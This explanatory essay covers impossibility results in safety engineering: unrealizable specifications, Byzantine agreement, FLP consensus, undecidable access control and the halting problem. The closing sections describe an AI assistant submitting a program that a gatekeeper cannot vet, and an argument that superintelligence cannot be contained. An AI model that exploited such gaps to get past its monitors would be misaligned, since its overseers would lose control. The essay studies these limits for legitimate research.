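# Can the way a safety problem is stated make it impossible to solve?

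## What a problem's formulation is and how it can rule out success

The formulation of a safety problem is the statement of the designers' task, and it has four parts. The requirement is what must be true in the world for the task to be done. The domain assumptions are claims about the world that the designers rely on but do not control. The permitted means are the equipment, money, methods and legal powers they may use. The standard of proof is the evidence they must produce before anyone accepts the result.

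The four parts of a problem's formulation, taken together, can leave no way to succeed, in which case a better team with more time would have failed too. Inquiries into safety failures usually look instead for a mistake in the work, such as a part that broke or a line of code that nobody tested. Computer scientists have defined this kind of impossibility precisely for systems that react continuously to their surroundings. Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system has to achieve, supplies terms that also apply, though less neatly, to public policy.

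### The formula

Much of that vocabulary comes from two software researchers, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, and their paper *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). They separate the requirement, R, from the specification, S, which describes what the machine itself must do. Between the two stand the domain assumptions, W. The designers' job is to find an S for which

$$W, S \vdash R$$

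where the symbol ⊢ means that the statements on its left together prove the one on its right. (Zave and Jackson wrote K, for knowledge, in 1997. The W, for world, came into use with a later paper.)

*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) uses a lift to show how much a program's success depends on W. Passengers want the car to rise to a floor and stop there, but the computer can only switch the motor and read a sensor at each floor. The sensor is on while the car is anywhere between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it, and a rising car coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops. A program that cuts the motor as soon as the sensor comes on will therefore leave the car a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is good enough. If the car actually coasts 12 inches, the same program, running without a fault, will stop it nearly four inches too high.

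Jackson then adds an unusual demand: if a passenger asks for a floor but gets out before the lift reaches it, the lift should cancel the request. This is easy to state, but no program can do it with ordinary lift equipment, because the buttons and sensors don't record who pressed which button or who got out. It would take new equipment, which Jackson considers outside software development. Whether the demand can be met therefore depends on what means are permitted, and it may become achievable if cameras are allowed in the car.

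Zave and Jackson also gave five conditions for finishing the search for S, which Jureta (2015) reproduces in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*. The customer must have accepted R. Someone must have checked, informally, that the domain assumptions are true. S must not constrain the environment, mention actions in which the machine takes no part, or refer to the future. There must be a proof that the assumptions and S imply R, and another that the assumptions and S are consistent. Without the ban on constraining the environment, a designer could cheat by writing "passengers never get out early" into the lift's specification, and the proof of R would succeed.

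A *formulation failure* means that there is no permitted S for which W and S together imply R. An *execution failure* means that some permitted S would have worked, but the team chose a different one or built it badly. Even many failed attempts are therefore weak evidence of a formulation failure, and one working design is enough to rule it out.

The formula is only about guarantees, though. If W and S do not imply R, then at least one course of events is compatible with everything the designers assumed and still violates R. Those events may never happen, so a system can run for years without an accident even if no guarantee is possible.

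### Realizability and the crossing gate

The exact version of "no permitted S would have worked" grew out of a question that the logician Alonzo Church posed in 1957. He asked whether, given a logical description of how a circuit's outputs should relate to an endless stream of inputs, one can construct a circuit that satisfies the description whatever the inputs are. According to Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, Julius Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved the problem in 1969 by treating it as a game between two players, one representing the environment and the other the system. In each round, the environment player picks the inputs and the system player picks the outputs. The system player wins if the whole endless record of inputs and outputs satisfies the description, or specification. A specification is *realizable* if the system player has a strategy that wins against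 every possible environment.

Two papers brought the idea to practical program specifications in 1989. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner worked out how to construct a system from a specification in temporal logic, a notation for claims about what is always or eventually true. Abadi, Lamport and Wolper (1989), in *Realizable and Unrealizable Specifications of Reactive Systems*, asked what makes a specification unrealizable. A specification may contradict itself or require a function that no computer can calculate. Their paper focuses on a less visible fault, which is specifying the behaviour of some part of the universe that the builder does not control.

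Take a gate across the road at a level crossing, with two rules:

- The gate must be down whenever a train is on the crossing.
- The gate must never stay down for more than 60 seconds at a stretch.

The rules are consistent, since a simple controller can satisfy both on a day when every train clears the crossing in 20 seconds. That controller would pass any test made up of such days. But if a train stops on the crossing for 61 seconds, every controller must break one of the rules. It breaks the safety rule if the gate is up at any moment in that time, and the time limit if the gate is down throughout. This is true even of a controller with perfect sensors and a gate that moves instantly.

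Knowing in advance what the environment will do would not help either. Abadi and colleagues compared a builder who cannot predict the environment at all with one who knows exactly what it will do. They proved that both builders can satisfy the same specifications within a very broad mathematical class, which includes nearly everything that engineers write. If a specification in that class is unrealizable, there is a single fixed behaviour of the environment under which every system fails, even one designed for that behaviour. In the crossing example, that behaviour is the train stalling, and an engineer who knew the minute it would stall still could not meet the specification.

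The two properties also differ in how hard they are to check. For specifications with finitely many states, a computer can determine in polynomial time whether any acceptable history exists. Abadi and colleagues' procedure for deciding whether a system exists takes exponential time, which helps explain why people stop after the faster check.

If nobody notices the problem at first, the milder outcome, by their account, is that the implementers discover it and send the specification back. The worse outcome is that they build something that matches a different description, so any proof about the original does not apply to the running system. At the crossing, somebody would decide what the gate does at second 61, probably without telling whoever wrote the rules.

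### Repairing the crossing

*The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) describes two kinds of repair, strengthening the assumptions about the environment and weakening the guarantees required of the system. It uses the term *unrealizable core* for a part of a specification that is unrealizable on its own. At the crossing, the core is the pair of rules, since a gate that is always down satisfies one rule and a gate that is always up satisfies the other. A repair therefore has to change one of the rules or add an assumption about trains.

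The repair by assumption makes the specification realizable by adding to W the claim that the crossing is never occupied for more than 60 seconds without a break. Limiting each train to 60 seconds is not enough, because two trains, one directly behind the other, could take 40 seconds each and keep the crossing occupied for 80. If the gate must come down 20 seconds before a train arrives, the limit on continuous occupation must be 40 seconds.

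*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) points out that a system built this way carries no guarantee for any course of events that violates the assumption. A controller that raises the gate at second 60 even if a train is standing on the crossing still meets the repaired specification.

Assumptions can also be too strong. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) gives an example from hardware design. A circuit must grant requests, but its environment can prevent this by constantly sending a cancel signal. Assuming that the environment never cancels makes the specification realizable, but the resulting circuit ignores the cancel signal, which defeats the signal's purpose. Assuming that no trains run would fix the crossing in the same way. Later researchers therefore tried to assume as little as possible. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis*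 (2016) computes the weakest assumption that makes a given specification realizable.

Assumptions are still legitimate. Abadi and Lamport (1994) observe in *Open Systems in TLA* that no system behaves as intended if its environment is hostile enough, so every guarantee rests on some assumption W about the environment. The practical question is whether that assumption is true.

Weakening the rule leaves W unchanged and changes R so that the gate must not stay down for more than 60 seconds *after the crossing is clear*. The controller then keeps the gate down for as long as the stalled train stands there, so road users no longer have a guaranteed limit on their wait. An ambulance may wait an hour, and whoever wrote the original time limit may have been thinking of ambulances.

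The owner could instead change other parts of the formulation. Allowing a bridge would change the permitted means and make both rules easy to satisfy, but the owner would have to pay for it. Or the owner could relax the standard of success, as *Synthesizing Approximate Implementations for Unrealizable Specifications* (2020) does, and look for a system that meets the original specification on as many input sequences as possible. This may well be sensible if trains stall on the crossing once in twenty years, because unrealizability is a worst-case result and doesn't show how often the worst case occurs.

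### Proofs about a world that does not exist

At the crossing, the original W is too weak for any S to succeed. The opposite error is to assume a W that is strong enough for the proof but false.

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. Two of the systems that slow an airliner on the runway, reverse thrust and the ground spoilers, are dangerous in flight. The spoilers are panels on the wings that destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Both systems had to work promptly on the ground and never in the air. A computer cannot directly detect whether a plane is on the ground, so the designers relied on indirect signs. Reverse thrust required weight on both main landing-gear legs. The spoilers required either that or fast-spinning wheels.

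Expecting a crosswind, the crew came in fast and slightly banked, and the right leg touched down about nine seconds before the left. On the flooded runway the wheels skimmed over the water and did not spin up. For those nine seconds the aircraft was on the runway but neither sign was present, so the software blocked the spoilers and the reversers, as its specification required. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, and two people died.

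The proof could have been entirely correct, but W contained the claim that an aircraft on the ground shows at least one of the two signs, and that evening the claim was false. The Polish investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions and treated the design of the braking logic as a contributing factor. Warsaw is not a formulation failure in the strict sense, because another specification for the same equipment, perhaps one with a lower weight threshold, might have met the requirement. The weak point was the condition that someone check the assumptions against the world, which no theorem can do.

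Jackson describes a similar gap at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A control-panel light was supposed to show whether a valve was shut, but it showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve. The panel indicated that the valve was shut when it was open, and this contributed to the accident.

The extreme case is a W that contradicts itself. Suppose one document on the crossing project states that every train clears within 60 seconds, and another that some trains break down on the crossing and take twenty minutes to move. In classical logic a contradiction implies everything, so one can prove from these assumptions that any controller satisfies both rules, even one that does nothing. The formula then holds without showing that the controller works, which is why Zave and Jackson also ask for a proof of consistency. Jureta shows that without this proof,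 every inconsistent specification becomes a solution.

It may not be enough for an assumption to be consistent. Suppose a controller has to meet its guarantees only if road traffic never queues at the gate. This assumption is consistent, but the controller can make it false by holding the gate down until a queue forms, and after that it no longer has to meet any guarantee. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) excludes such cases by counting a statement as an assumption only if the environment has a strategy that keeps it true whatever the system does. Checking this can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the length of the statement, so the check is itself a large computation for large specifications.

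### Four meanings of "unachievable"

People who call a safety goal impossible may have any of these in mind:

1. No permitted system meets the requirement.
2. No general check can tell the systems that meet it from those that do not.
3. Nobody can show, before the system goes into use, that it meets the requirement.
4. Nobody has settled what meeting the requirement would be.

The crossing gate and Jackson's lift passenger belong under the first. Only there is the system itself missing.

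Many good systems can exist even when there is no general way to check for them. If a question about programs is undecidable, no single procedure can answer it correctly, in finite time, for every program. But anyone can write a short program that obviously never deletes a file. Realizability itself can be undecidable. Finkbeiner recounts Pnueli and Rosner's finding that Church's problem becomes undecidable for systems of as few as two independent processes. A designer may still have a good solution to a particular specification of that kind.

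When the obstacle is the demand for proof before use, the right system may already exist. If the system must be extremely reliable and testing is the only accepted evidence, there may not be time to do enough testing. Changing R would be a strange response, because the obstacle is the standard of proof.

If success has no definition, one cannot write the formula down. Jackson's example is the word "flight". It is unclear whether a cancelled flight counts as a flight, or how many flights there are when two planes fly one busy shuttle service at the same time. Any safety rule about flights is then unclear in the same ways. He recommends starting with things that people can recognise reliably, such as planes, take-offs and landings, and defining a "trip" from those. This works for airlines, but it is much less clear that "human values" has any such parts to build on.

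Misunderstanding what is wrong with a problem's formulation leads to bad repairs. Someone who hears "undecidable" and concludes that safe programs do not exist will give up on something achievable. If the goal is undefined but someone treats it as merely hard to prove, they will do a lot of testing with no definite criterion to test against.

### The wrong problem, and the problem as an excuse

A task can also be achievable and still be the wrong one. Statisticians call rejecting a true hypothesis an error of the first kind, and failing to reject a false one an error of the second kind. In *On Systemic Problem Solving and the Error of the Third Kind* (1974), Ian Mitroff and Tom Featheringham added a third kind, solving the wrong problem. In this case a system can satisfy R, unlike in a formulation failure, but R is not what anyone needed. If most deaths at a crossing are of pedestrians who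 walk around the gate, perfecting the gate's timing is an error of the third kind.

Any repair that makes an unachievable task achievable, whether by weakening a rule or adding an assumption, may leave a task that is no longer worth achieving. A realizability test can prove mathematically that a system exists for the rewritten task, but it can't show whether the repair gave up something that mattered.

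One objection to this way of thinking is that it gives poor engineers an excuse. A contractor whose gate does not work can point to the 60-second rule and say that nobody could have complied. This is a good objection, and the definitions answer part of it, because the contractor has to show that *every* permitted system fails, not just that he tried hard. For formal specifications, the standard form of this evidence is a *counter-strategy*, an explicit recipe by which the environment defeats any system. *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) starts from a counter-strategy and uses it to suggest the missing assumptions. In the gate example, the counter-strategy is for a train to stop and stay, and anyone can check that this defeats every permitted system.

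An impossible task also does not excuse every failure that happens under it. If the gate stays up in front of an ordinary moving train, that is bad work, even though no system could guarantee both rules. Jackson attributes the failures of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, to relatively straightforward programming errors, and contrasts them with disasters produced by systems whose software met its specification.

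The objection is stronger when a problem has no formal specification. No algorithm produces a counter-strategy for a law or a weapons programme, so anyone who claims the problem was impossible has to argue about what was assumed and which means were permitted. Both are often vague enough to dispute afterwards, and the people who know them best may be the ones who need an excuse for failing.

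## Getting computers to agree when one of them may be faulty

Computers that fly an aircraft or steer a rocket must produce a correct command every 10 to 100 milliseconds, depending on the application, according to the engineers Lala and Harper. Any one computer may fail, so designers install several, run the same calculation on each and take a majority vote. The vote works only if the healthy computers all start from the same input. But each reading comes from a single sensor unit, and a failing unit may send 200 knots to one computer and 250 to another, which then get different results even though both calculate correctly.

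Pease, Shostak and Lamport gave the first exact treatment of this problem in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980). According to RVS, a German research group that studies system safety, the work apparently grew out of a project at their institute, SRI International, to verify the software of an early digital flight computer called SIFT. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) retold the problem as a story in which some of the generals besieging a city are traitors. Faults that look different to different observers are still called *Byzantine faults* after that paper.

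In the 1982 version, one machine has a value to send to the others, and the requirement has two conditions:

- All healthy receivers use the same value.
- If the sender is healthy, they use the value that it sent.

The domain assumptions are that the network delivers every message correctly, that a receiver knows who sent each message and notices when one is missing, and that at most one machine is faulty. Nobody knows which machine is faulty, and a faulty machine may send anything or nothing. The only permitted means are messages between pairs of machines, and each sender fully controls what its messages contain.

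### Why three machines are not enough

Before 1980, engineers generally assumed that a system of three machines could tolerate a fault in one of them, according to Lamport's later note on the first paper. Suppose the three machines are a sensor and two computers, A and B. The sensor sends each computer the value "high" or "low", and each computer reports to the other what it received. Three cases show the problem.

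| Faulty machine | Sensor to A | Sensor to B | A's report to B | B's report to A | What the conditions require |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | high | high | high | low | A uses "high" |
| A | low | low | high | low | B uses "low" |
| Sensor | high | low | high | low | A and B use the same value |

If B is faulty, A receives "high" from the sensor and "low" from B. The sensor is healthy, so A must use "high". If the sensor is faulty, A receives the same two messages. A program can act only on what it receives, so A uses "high" here too. B receives "low" from the sensor and "high" from A both when A is faulty and when the sensor is. B must use "low" when A is faulty, so it also uses "low" when the sensor is faulty. Whatever program the designers chose, then, A uses "high" and B uses "low" when the sensor is faulty, although both are healthy.

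Further questions do not help, because the faulty machine can answer each one as a healthy machine would in the other case. Pease and colleagues proved formally that no method works, even with infinitely many rounds of messages. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of the informal argument, although its conclusion is correct, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results about such methods.

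This formulation failure arises because A and B each have only part of the information. Anyone who knew which machine was faulty could ignore it. At the level crossing, by contrast, even an engineer who knew exactly when the train would stall could not satisfy both rules. A public AI assistant may face a similar lack of information when an attacker and a defender send it the same request.

### Four machines for one fault

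Adding a third computer, C, solves the problem. The sensor sends its value to all three computers, each computer passes on what it received to the other two, and each then takes the majority of its three values. If C is faulty, A gets the correct value from both the sensor and B, which outvotes whatever C reports, and the same holds for B. If the sensor is faulty, all three computers work correctly and pass on exactly what they received, so they end up with the same three values, right or wrong, and the same majority. If no two values match, they all use the same default.

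In general, tolerating *m* faulty machines requires at least 3*m* + 1 machines in total, which means four for one fault and seven for two. Lamport and colleagues prove this from the three-machine result. Suppose a method let six machines tolerate two faults. Three real machines could then each simulate two of the six. One faulty real machine would corrupt at most two simulated ones, which the method can tolerate, so the three real machines could tolerate one fault. The three-machine result rules this out, so six machines cannot tolerate two faults.

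Lamport and colleagues show that requiring only rough agreement among the healthy machines does not reduce the number of machines needed. In their story, the commander names a time of attack. His loyal lieutenants must attack within ten minutes of one another and, if he is loyal, within ten minutes of the time he named. If three generals could manage this with one traitor among them, they could also agree exactly on whether to attack or retreat. The commander would send 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant who settled on 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one who settled on 1:50 or later would retreat. Anyone in between would ask the other lieutenant and copy his decision, or retreat if he had not made one either. Two loyal lieutenants would settle on times within ten minutes of each other, so their first decisions could not conflict and they would always end up agreeing.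 But three generals cannot reach exact agreement if one may be a traitor, so they cannot reach rough agreement either.

The extra machines also have to exchange many messages. The method for *m* faults takes *m* + 1 rounds, and with seven machines and two faults the last round alone can take 120 messages. Lamport and colleagues conclude that the only way to reduce these requirements is to make assumptions about what kind of failure may occur.

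### Signatures

The proof for three machines depends on B's ability to report "low" when the sensor sent "high". Suppose the sensor signs each value with a signature that only it can produce and every machine can check. A faulty B can still withhold the message, but it can't alter it without A detecting the change. If the sensor is faulty and signs "high" for A and "low" for B, the two computers exchange the signed messages, detect the conflict, and both use the default.

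With signatures, the bound of 3*m* + 1 no longer applies. Pease and colleagues, and later Lamport and colleagues, give methods that work for any number of machines and any number of faults, although a majority vote on the final commands still needs more healthy computers than faulty ones. The requirement is the same as before, but an assumption about what a faulty machine can do has changed.

That assumption is never quite certain, because a signature is only a string of data and a faulty machine could produce the right string by chance. Lamport and colleagues say that designers can make this as improbable as they like, so the guarantee holds with very high probability instead of always. A simple calculation with a secret number is enough to protect against random breakdowns, but protecting against a malicious operator requires real cryptography.

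People who build such equipment have been less impressed with cryptography. *The Real Byzantine Generals* (Driscoll, Hall, Paulitsch and colleagues, 2004) states that it is not a useful solution in actual systems, and that most solutions need a circuit that turns an ambiguous signal into one that every receiver reads the same way.

### The cracked diode

For years many engineers doubted that hardware that appeared to be working would ever send different values to different recipients. RVS suggests that practitioners did not take the problem very seriously at first partly because of the cost of the solutions.

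On 13 May 2008, technicians were loading fuel into a Space Shuttle when one of its four main computers disagreed with the other three. Three seconds later a second computer disagreed with all the others, and during troubleshooting the remaining two disagreed with each other. NASA's *Test Stories*, a wiki page on such failures, reports that the fault was a cracked diode in a unit that passed data to all four computers, none of which was faulty. The crack weakened some of the electrical pulses, and computers with less sensitive receivers missed them. As the crack widened, more of the receivers missed pulses.

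The Shuttle failed at a task that is achievable under the theorem. According to NASA's page, four computers were enough to tolerate a fault of this kind, but the designers of the fault-handling software had got it wrong. An earlier failure had occurred in a laboratory more than 25 years before, when a technician fitted the wrong resistors to the end of a data line and the resulting reflections split the four computers two against two.

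Similar faults have appeared elsewhere. Experimenters fired heavy ions at a chip for TTP/C, a data network designed for cars, and in some runs the damaged chip transmitted slightly too early. Chips with fast clocks accepted the message and the rest rejected it. The network then split into two groups that could not communicate, and in several tests the whole system failed. RVS also summarises a 2003 account by Driscoll and three co-authors, in which a series of incidents in the control system of a major airliner type nearly led the authorities to ground the aircraft.

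None of this shows how common Byzantine faults are, but Driscoll's *Murphy Was an Optimist* gives a good reason to distrust a designer who says they can't happen. He estimates that a designer halfway through a 40-year career has less than 5,000 hours of hands-on experience with real systems. Safety-critical systems usually must average ten million to a billion hours between failures, so a fault that a designer has never seen may still happen far too often.

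### When nobody can tell a dead machine from a slow one

The method for four machines assumes that a receiver can notice a missing message. In practice this means using a time-out, which Lamport and colleagues say requires a known limit on how long a message can take and clocks that stay close together. Designers of a flight computer can provide both, with dedicated wiring and regular clock corrections. On a large network, a message may take a millisecond or a minute, so silence may mean either that the other machine has crashed or that its message is late.

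Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), asked what is possible without any limit on delay. Their machines never send false messages. At most one machine may crash, and the network eventually delivers every message to any machine that keeps running. Each machine starts with a 0 or a 1, and the requirement is weak:

- No two machines may decide on different values.
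- Both values must be possible outcomes, which rules out a program that always picks 0.
- Some machine must eventually decide.

They proved that no deterministic method meets all of these conditions. In a deterministic method, each machine's state and the message it receives determine what it does next. According to The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* (2008), the proof settled a dispute that had lasted five to ten years in the field.

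The proof assumes that such a method exists and then constructs a run in which it never finishes. A state of the whole system is *undecided* if it can still lead to either value, depending on the order in which messages arrive. The proof first shows that at least one starting state is undecided. If the starting values always fixed the outcome, some combinations of them would lead to 0 and others to 1. Any combination can be turned into any other by changing one machine's value at a time, so at some step, changing the value of a single machine, P, would switch the outcome. But P may crash before it sends anything. The others must still decide, and nothing they receive depends on P's value, so they can reach the same decision whichever value P had. This contradicts the assumption that the starting values always fixed the outcome.

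It remains to show that the system can stay undecided. Take an undecided state and any message waiting for P. The claim is that the network can deliver this message, perhaps after some others, and leave the system undecided. If it could not, there would be two states, one step apart, such that delivering the message in the earlier state fixed the outcome at 0, say, and delivering it in the later state fixed it at 1. There are two possibilities for the step between them:

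- The step belongs to another machine, Q. The two steps do not affect each other, so the system ends in the same state whichever comes first. But this means that a state fixed at 0 can lead to a state fixed at 1, which is a contradiction.
- The step belongs to P. Suppose P goes silent in the earlier state. The others must decide without it, because it may have crashed. If P was only slow, it can then resume and take its steps in either order, one of which leads to a state fixed at 0 and the other to a state fixed at 1. The others have already decided, so one of these is impossible.

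The network can repeat this forever, delivering the oldest waiting message to each machine in turn. No machine crashes and every message arrives, but no machine ever decides. The possibility of a crash is enough to prevent a decision, because every method has to let the other machines go on without P.

Like the crossing gate result, this one describes a worst case, because the machines fail to agree only under a very particular sequence of delays. But a similar problem arises in practice in databases, where several machines must all record a transaction or all discard it. Fischer and colleagues note that the methods then in use all seemed to have a period in which one slow machine could make the rest wait indefinitely. Their theorem implies that every such method has such a period, unless its designers assume more about timing or failures.

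### Never wrong or never stuck

Computer scientists distinguish two kinds of guarantee. A *safety property* is a guarantee that something bad never happens, for example that two machines never decide differently. A *liveness property* is a guarantee that something good eventually happens, for example that a machine decides. A violation of a safety property happens at a definite moment, but a violation of a liveness property does not, because however long a machine has gone without deciding, it might still decide later.

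Fischer and colleagues called for more realistic assumptions about timing and for less strict requirements, rather than concluding that agreement is hopeless in practice. Later solutions used both approaches.

One approach is to assume that message delays will eventually stay within a limit. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) studies systems between the extremes of known, constant limits on delay and no limits at all. In one version, limits exist but the designers don't know them, while in another, the designers know the limits but can't predict when they will begin to hold. A method can then keep agreement safe throughout and make progress once the network settles, as DISC's *The 2007 Edsger W. Dijkstra Prize in Distributed Computing* (2007) explains in describing the paper's contribution. A time-out that expires too early wastes a round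 but doesn't cause disagreement. However, nobody can promise in advance when the machines will decide, and they may never do so if the network never settles.

Another solution is to let the machines flip coins. Constructing a run in which they never decide requires knowing how each machine will respond to each message, and coin flips make the responses unpredictable. Michael Ben-Or published a method of this kind in 1983. With probability 1, enough coins eventually land the same way for the machines to decide. However, a decision is no longer certain, there is no fixed limit on the number of rounds, and the wait can be very long when many machines flip separate coins.

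Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg (1996) instead added a *failure detector*, a component that gives each machine a list of the others that may have crashed. The list may be wrong for a long time. The machines can still agree if a majority of them stay up, every crashed machine eventually appears on the list for good, and, from some point on, at least one healthy machine never appears on it. Building such a detector still requires some assumption about timing, but that assumption is now part of the detector, so engineers can examine it separately.

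Paxos, which Lamport published in 1998, prevents machines from deciding on different values however long messages are delayed, but it doesn't guarantee that they will reach a decision. A machine that wants to propose a value first picks a number and asks the others to promise to ignore any proposal with a lower number. Once a majority has promised, it asks them to accept its value. If any of them has already accepted a value, the proposer must use the accepted value with the highest proposal number instead of its own. A value becomes final when a majority accepts it. Any two majorities share at least one machine, so a later proposer always learns of a final value and has to propose it again.

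Paxos can still stall. Suppose one machine collects promises for proposal 1, but another collects promises for proposal 2 before the first can get its value accepted. The others now refuse proposal 1, so the first machine returns with proposal 3, which blocks proposal 2, and the cycle can repeat without a decision. In practice the machines use time-outs to choose a single leader, which usually ends the stall quickly. A wrong time-out may produce two leaders and delay the decision, but it can never lead the machines to decide on two different values.

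Paxos in this form tolerates crashes but not false messages. Castro and Liskov (1999) wrote that earlier methods for Byzantine faults either assumed limits on timing or were too slow to use. Their paper, *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, presents a method that handles both false messages and unpredictable delays. It keeps the machines in agreement on a network like the internet as long as fewer than a third are faulty, and it needs some limit on the growth of delays only to make progress.

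Since 1985, engineers have known that they must choose which condition to give up, and the right choice depends on the application. A bank's database can give up guaranteed progress, because a customer is much better off waiting a minute than having two branches record different balances. A flight computer that must act within a tenth of a second cannot, because an answer with no deadline is as bad for the pilot as no answer. Its designers have to pay for wiring and clocks that keep delays within fixed limits.

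## Checking in advance that a program will never do a forbidden thing

No system could meet the requirement in the level crossing example or the one with three flight computers. It is easy to write a program that never does some forbidden thing, but it is difficult to meet the demand for a single procedure that can inspect any program before it runs and always determine correctly whether it will ever do that thing.

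### Who might gain access to a file

An early version of this demand arose in operating systems that many people share. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether a user could ever gain a given right, such as the right to read a certain file. They described a system by an *access matrix*, a table with a row for each user or running program and a column for each thing that somebody may want to use. In one of their examples, Sam has created two files and has allowed Joe to run one and read the other:

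| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

The matrix changes only through *commands*, which the system's designers fix in advance. A command checks that certain cells contain certain rights, then carries out a list of basic operations. The six basic operations are entering or deleting a right, creating or destroying a user, and creating or destroying an object such as a file. When Sam lets Joe read a file, the command checks that Sam owns the file, then enters "read" in Joe's row.

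A right *leaks* if some sequence of commands can enter it into a cell that did not contain it. Before Sam gives Joe a right, he would like to know whether it could then leak to a stranger. (He has to leave himself and anyone he trusts out of the matrix first, or his own power to grant the right would count as a leak.)

In many systems this is easy to check. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, describe one in which Alice owns a file that nobody has the right to read. The only command that grants that right requires the person granting it to have it already, so nobody will ever be able to read the file.

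Harrison and colleagues proved, however, that no procedure gives the right answer for every matrix and every set of commands. Their proof makes the matrix imitate a Turing machine, a very simple model of a computer that can nevertheless carry out any computation. The machine has a tape divided into cells, with one symbol in each, and a head that reads one cell at a time. It is always in one of a finite number of states. A typical rule is "in state *q*, on reading X, write Y, move one cell left and change to state *p*". The translation works as follows:

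- Each tape cell becomes a user, and each user owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
- The symbol in a cell becomes a right that this user has over itself.
- The machine's state becomes another such right, which belongs to the user whose cell the head is reading.

The rule above then becomes a command that acts on two neighbouring users. It checks that the first user owns the second and that the second has the rights *q* and X. It then deletes those two rights, gives Y to the second user and gives *p* to the first. If the head moves past the last cell used so far, another command creates a new user. At most one command can apply at any moment, so the matrix goes through the same steps as the machine. The right that stands for the machine's final state leaks if and only if the machine finishes.

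A procedure that could detect every possible leak could therefore also determine whether any given computation ever finishes. This is the *halting problem*, which Alan Turing proved undecidable in 1936. If a procedure D could always determine whether a program halts on a given input, someone could write a program G that takes a program's code and uses D to check whether that program halts when its input is its own code. G would then run forever if D outputs "halts", and halt if D outputs "runs forever". When G is run on its own code, D's output about G is wrong in either case, so D cannot exist.

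### Simpler commands, decidable questions

Harrison and colleagues did find a procedure for checking whether a right can leak in systems where each command performs only one basic operation. Such a command cannot both create a user and give it a right, so later commands cannot distinguish between new users, and any leak possible with many new users is also possible with one. This limits the length of the shortest sequence of commands that leaks a right, and a computer can try every sequence up to that length. But even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations, and Harrison and colleagues admitted that such systems were too restricted to be realistic.

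Tripunitara and Li later found a mistake in the proof. It left out commands that delete rights, but these matter because under the 1976 definition a right leaks even if a command only restores it to a cell after an earlier command deleted it from there. They repaired the proof and suggested that Harrison and colleagues had probably meant that a right leaks only when it appears in a cell that lacked it at the start. The general question is also undecidable under that definition.

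The general question stays undecidable even if nobody can delete or destroy anything, according to Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*. Banning the creation of users and files makes it decidable, because the matrix can then take only finitely many forms. But Harrison and colleagues showed that the check probably still takes exponential time.

In the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder published the *take-grant model*, which allows a much faster check. The check's running time grows only in proportion to the size of the system, according to *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*. Designers who use the model cannot invent their own commands. A user with a "take" right over another may copy any right the other has, and a user with a "grant" right over another may give the other any right of its own. Users can otherwise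 only create things and give up rights. Rights can therefore spread only along chains of these "take" and "grant" links, and the check is a search for a suitable chain.

### "Solve this puzzle, then open the safe"

The halting problem also limits what anyone can determine about ordinary programs. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines an AI assistant that writes small programs and a gatekeeper that must decide from the code whether each may run. One operation, opening a safe, is forbidden. Suppose the assistant submits a program that runs an arbitrary computation and opens the safe only if that computation finishes. A gatekeeper that judged every such program correctly would have solved the halting problem.

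Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that if some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no procedure can determine for every program whether it has that behaviour. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) applied this kind of argument to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. They define containment as using a control program that stops the AI from acting if its actions would harm people and lets it act otherwise. They construct a program that runs an arbitrary computation and then harms people, and conclude that no procedure can recognise every harmful program.

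This result is about programs in general. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine must be able to run any program on any input. They conclude that total containment is impossible, and that in practice any judgement of whether a machine is harmful will have an error rate that can be made arbitrarily small but never zero.

### What finite evidence can confirm

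Pérez-Acle separates two tasks that the word "undecidable" runs together, confirming that a program breaks a rule and confirming that it obeys one. In both cases the evidence must be a *certificate*, something finite that a computer can check in finite time, although finding it may take any amount of time. The results differ for three rules:

| Rule | Can certificates confirm every violation? | Can certificates confirm every case of compliance? |
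|---|---|---|
| The program never opens the safe | Yes | No |
| Its published report does not depend on a secret | No | No |
| It eventually answers every request | No | No |

For the first rule, the certificate of a violation is the number of steps after which the safe opens. Anyone can check it by running the program for that many steps. But if every program that never opens the safe also had a certificate, a gatekeeper could search for both kinds at once and would eventually find one, which would decide the halting problem.

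The rule about secrets requires a program to publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it receives. Two reports that have agreed so far may still differ later. If one run has published a figure and the second has not, there may be a leak, or the second may just be slow, which does not count as a leak because the rule ignores timing. Some leaks are easy to confirm, such as when the reports begin with different figures, but no set of certificates covers every leak.

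Checking that a program will eventually answer every request is no easier. A program may answer a thousand requests and never answer the next, or stay silent for an hour and answer a minute later. A gatekeeper watching a silent program cannot tell whether it will ever answer, just as a computer cannot tell a crashed machine from a slow one. Even reading the program's code does not always help.

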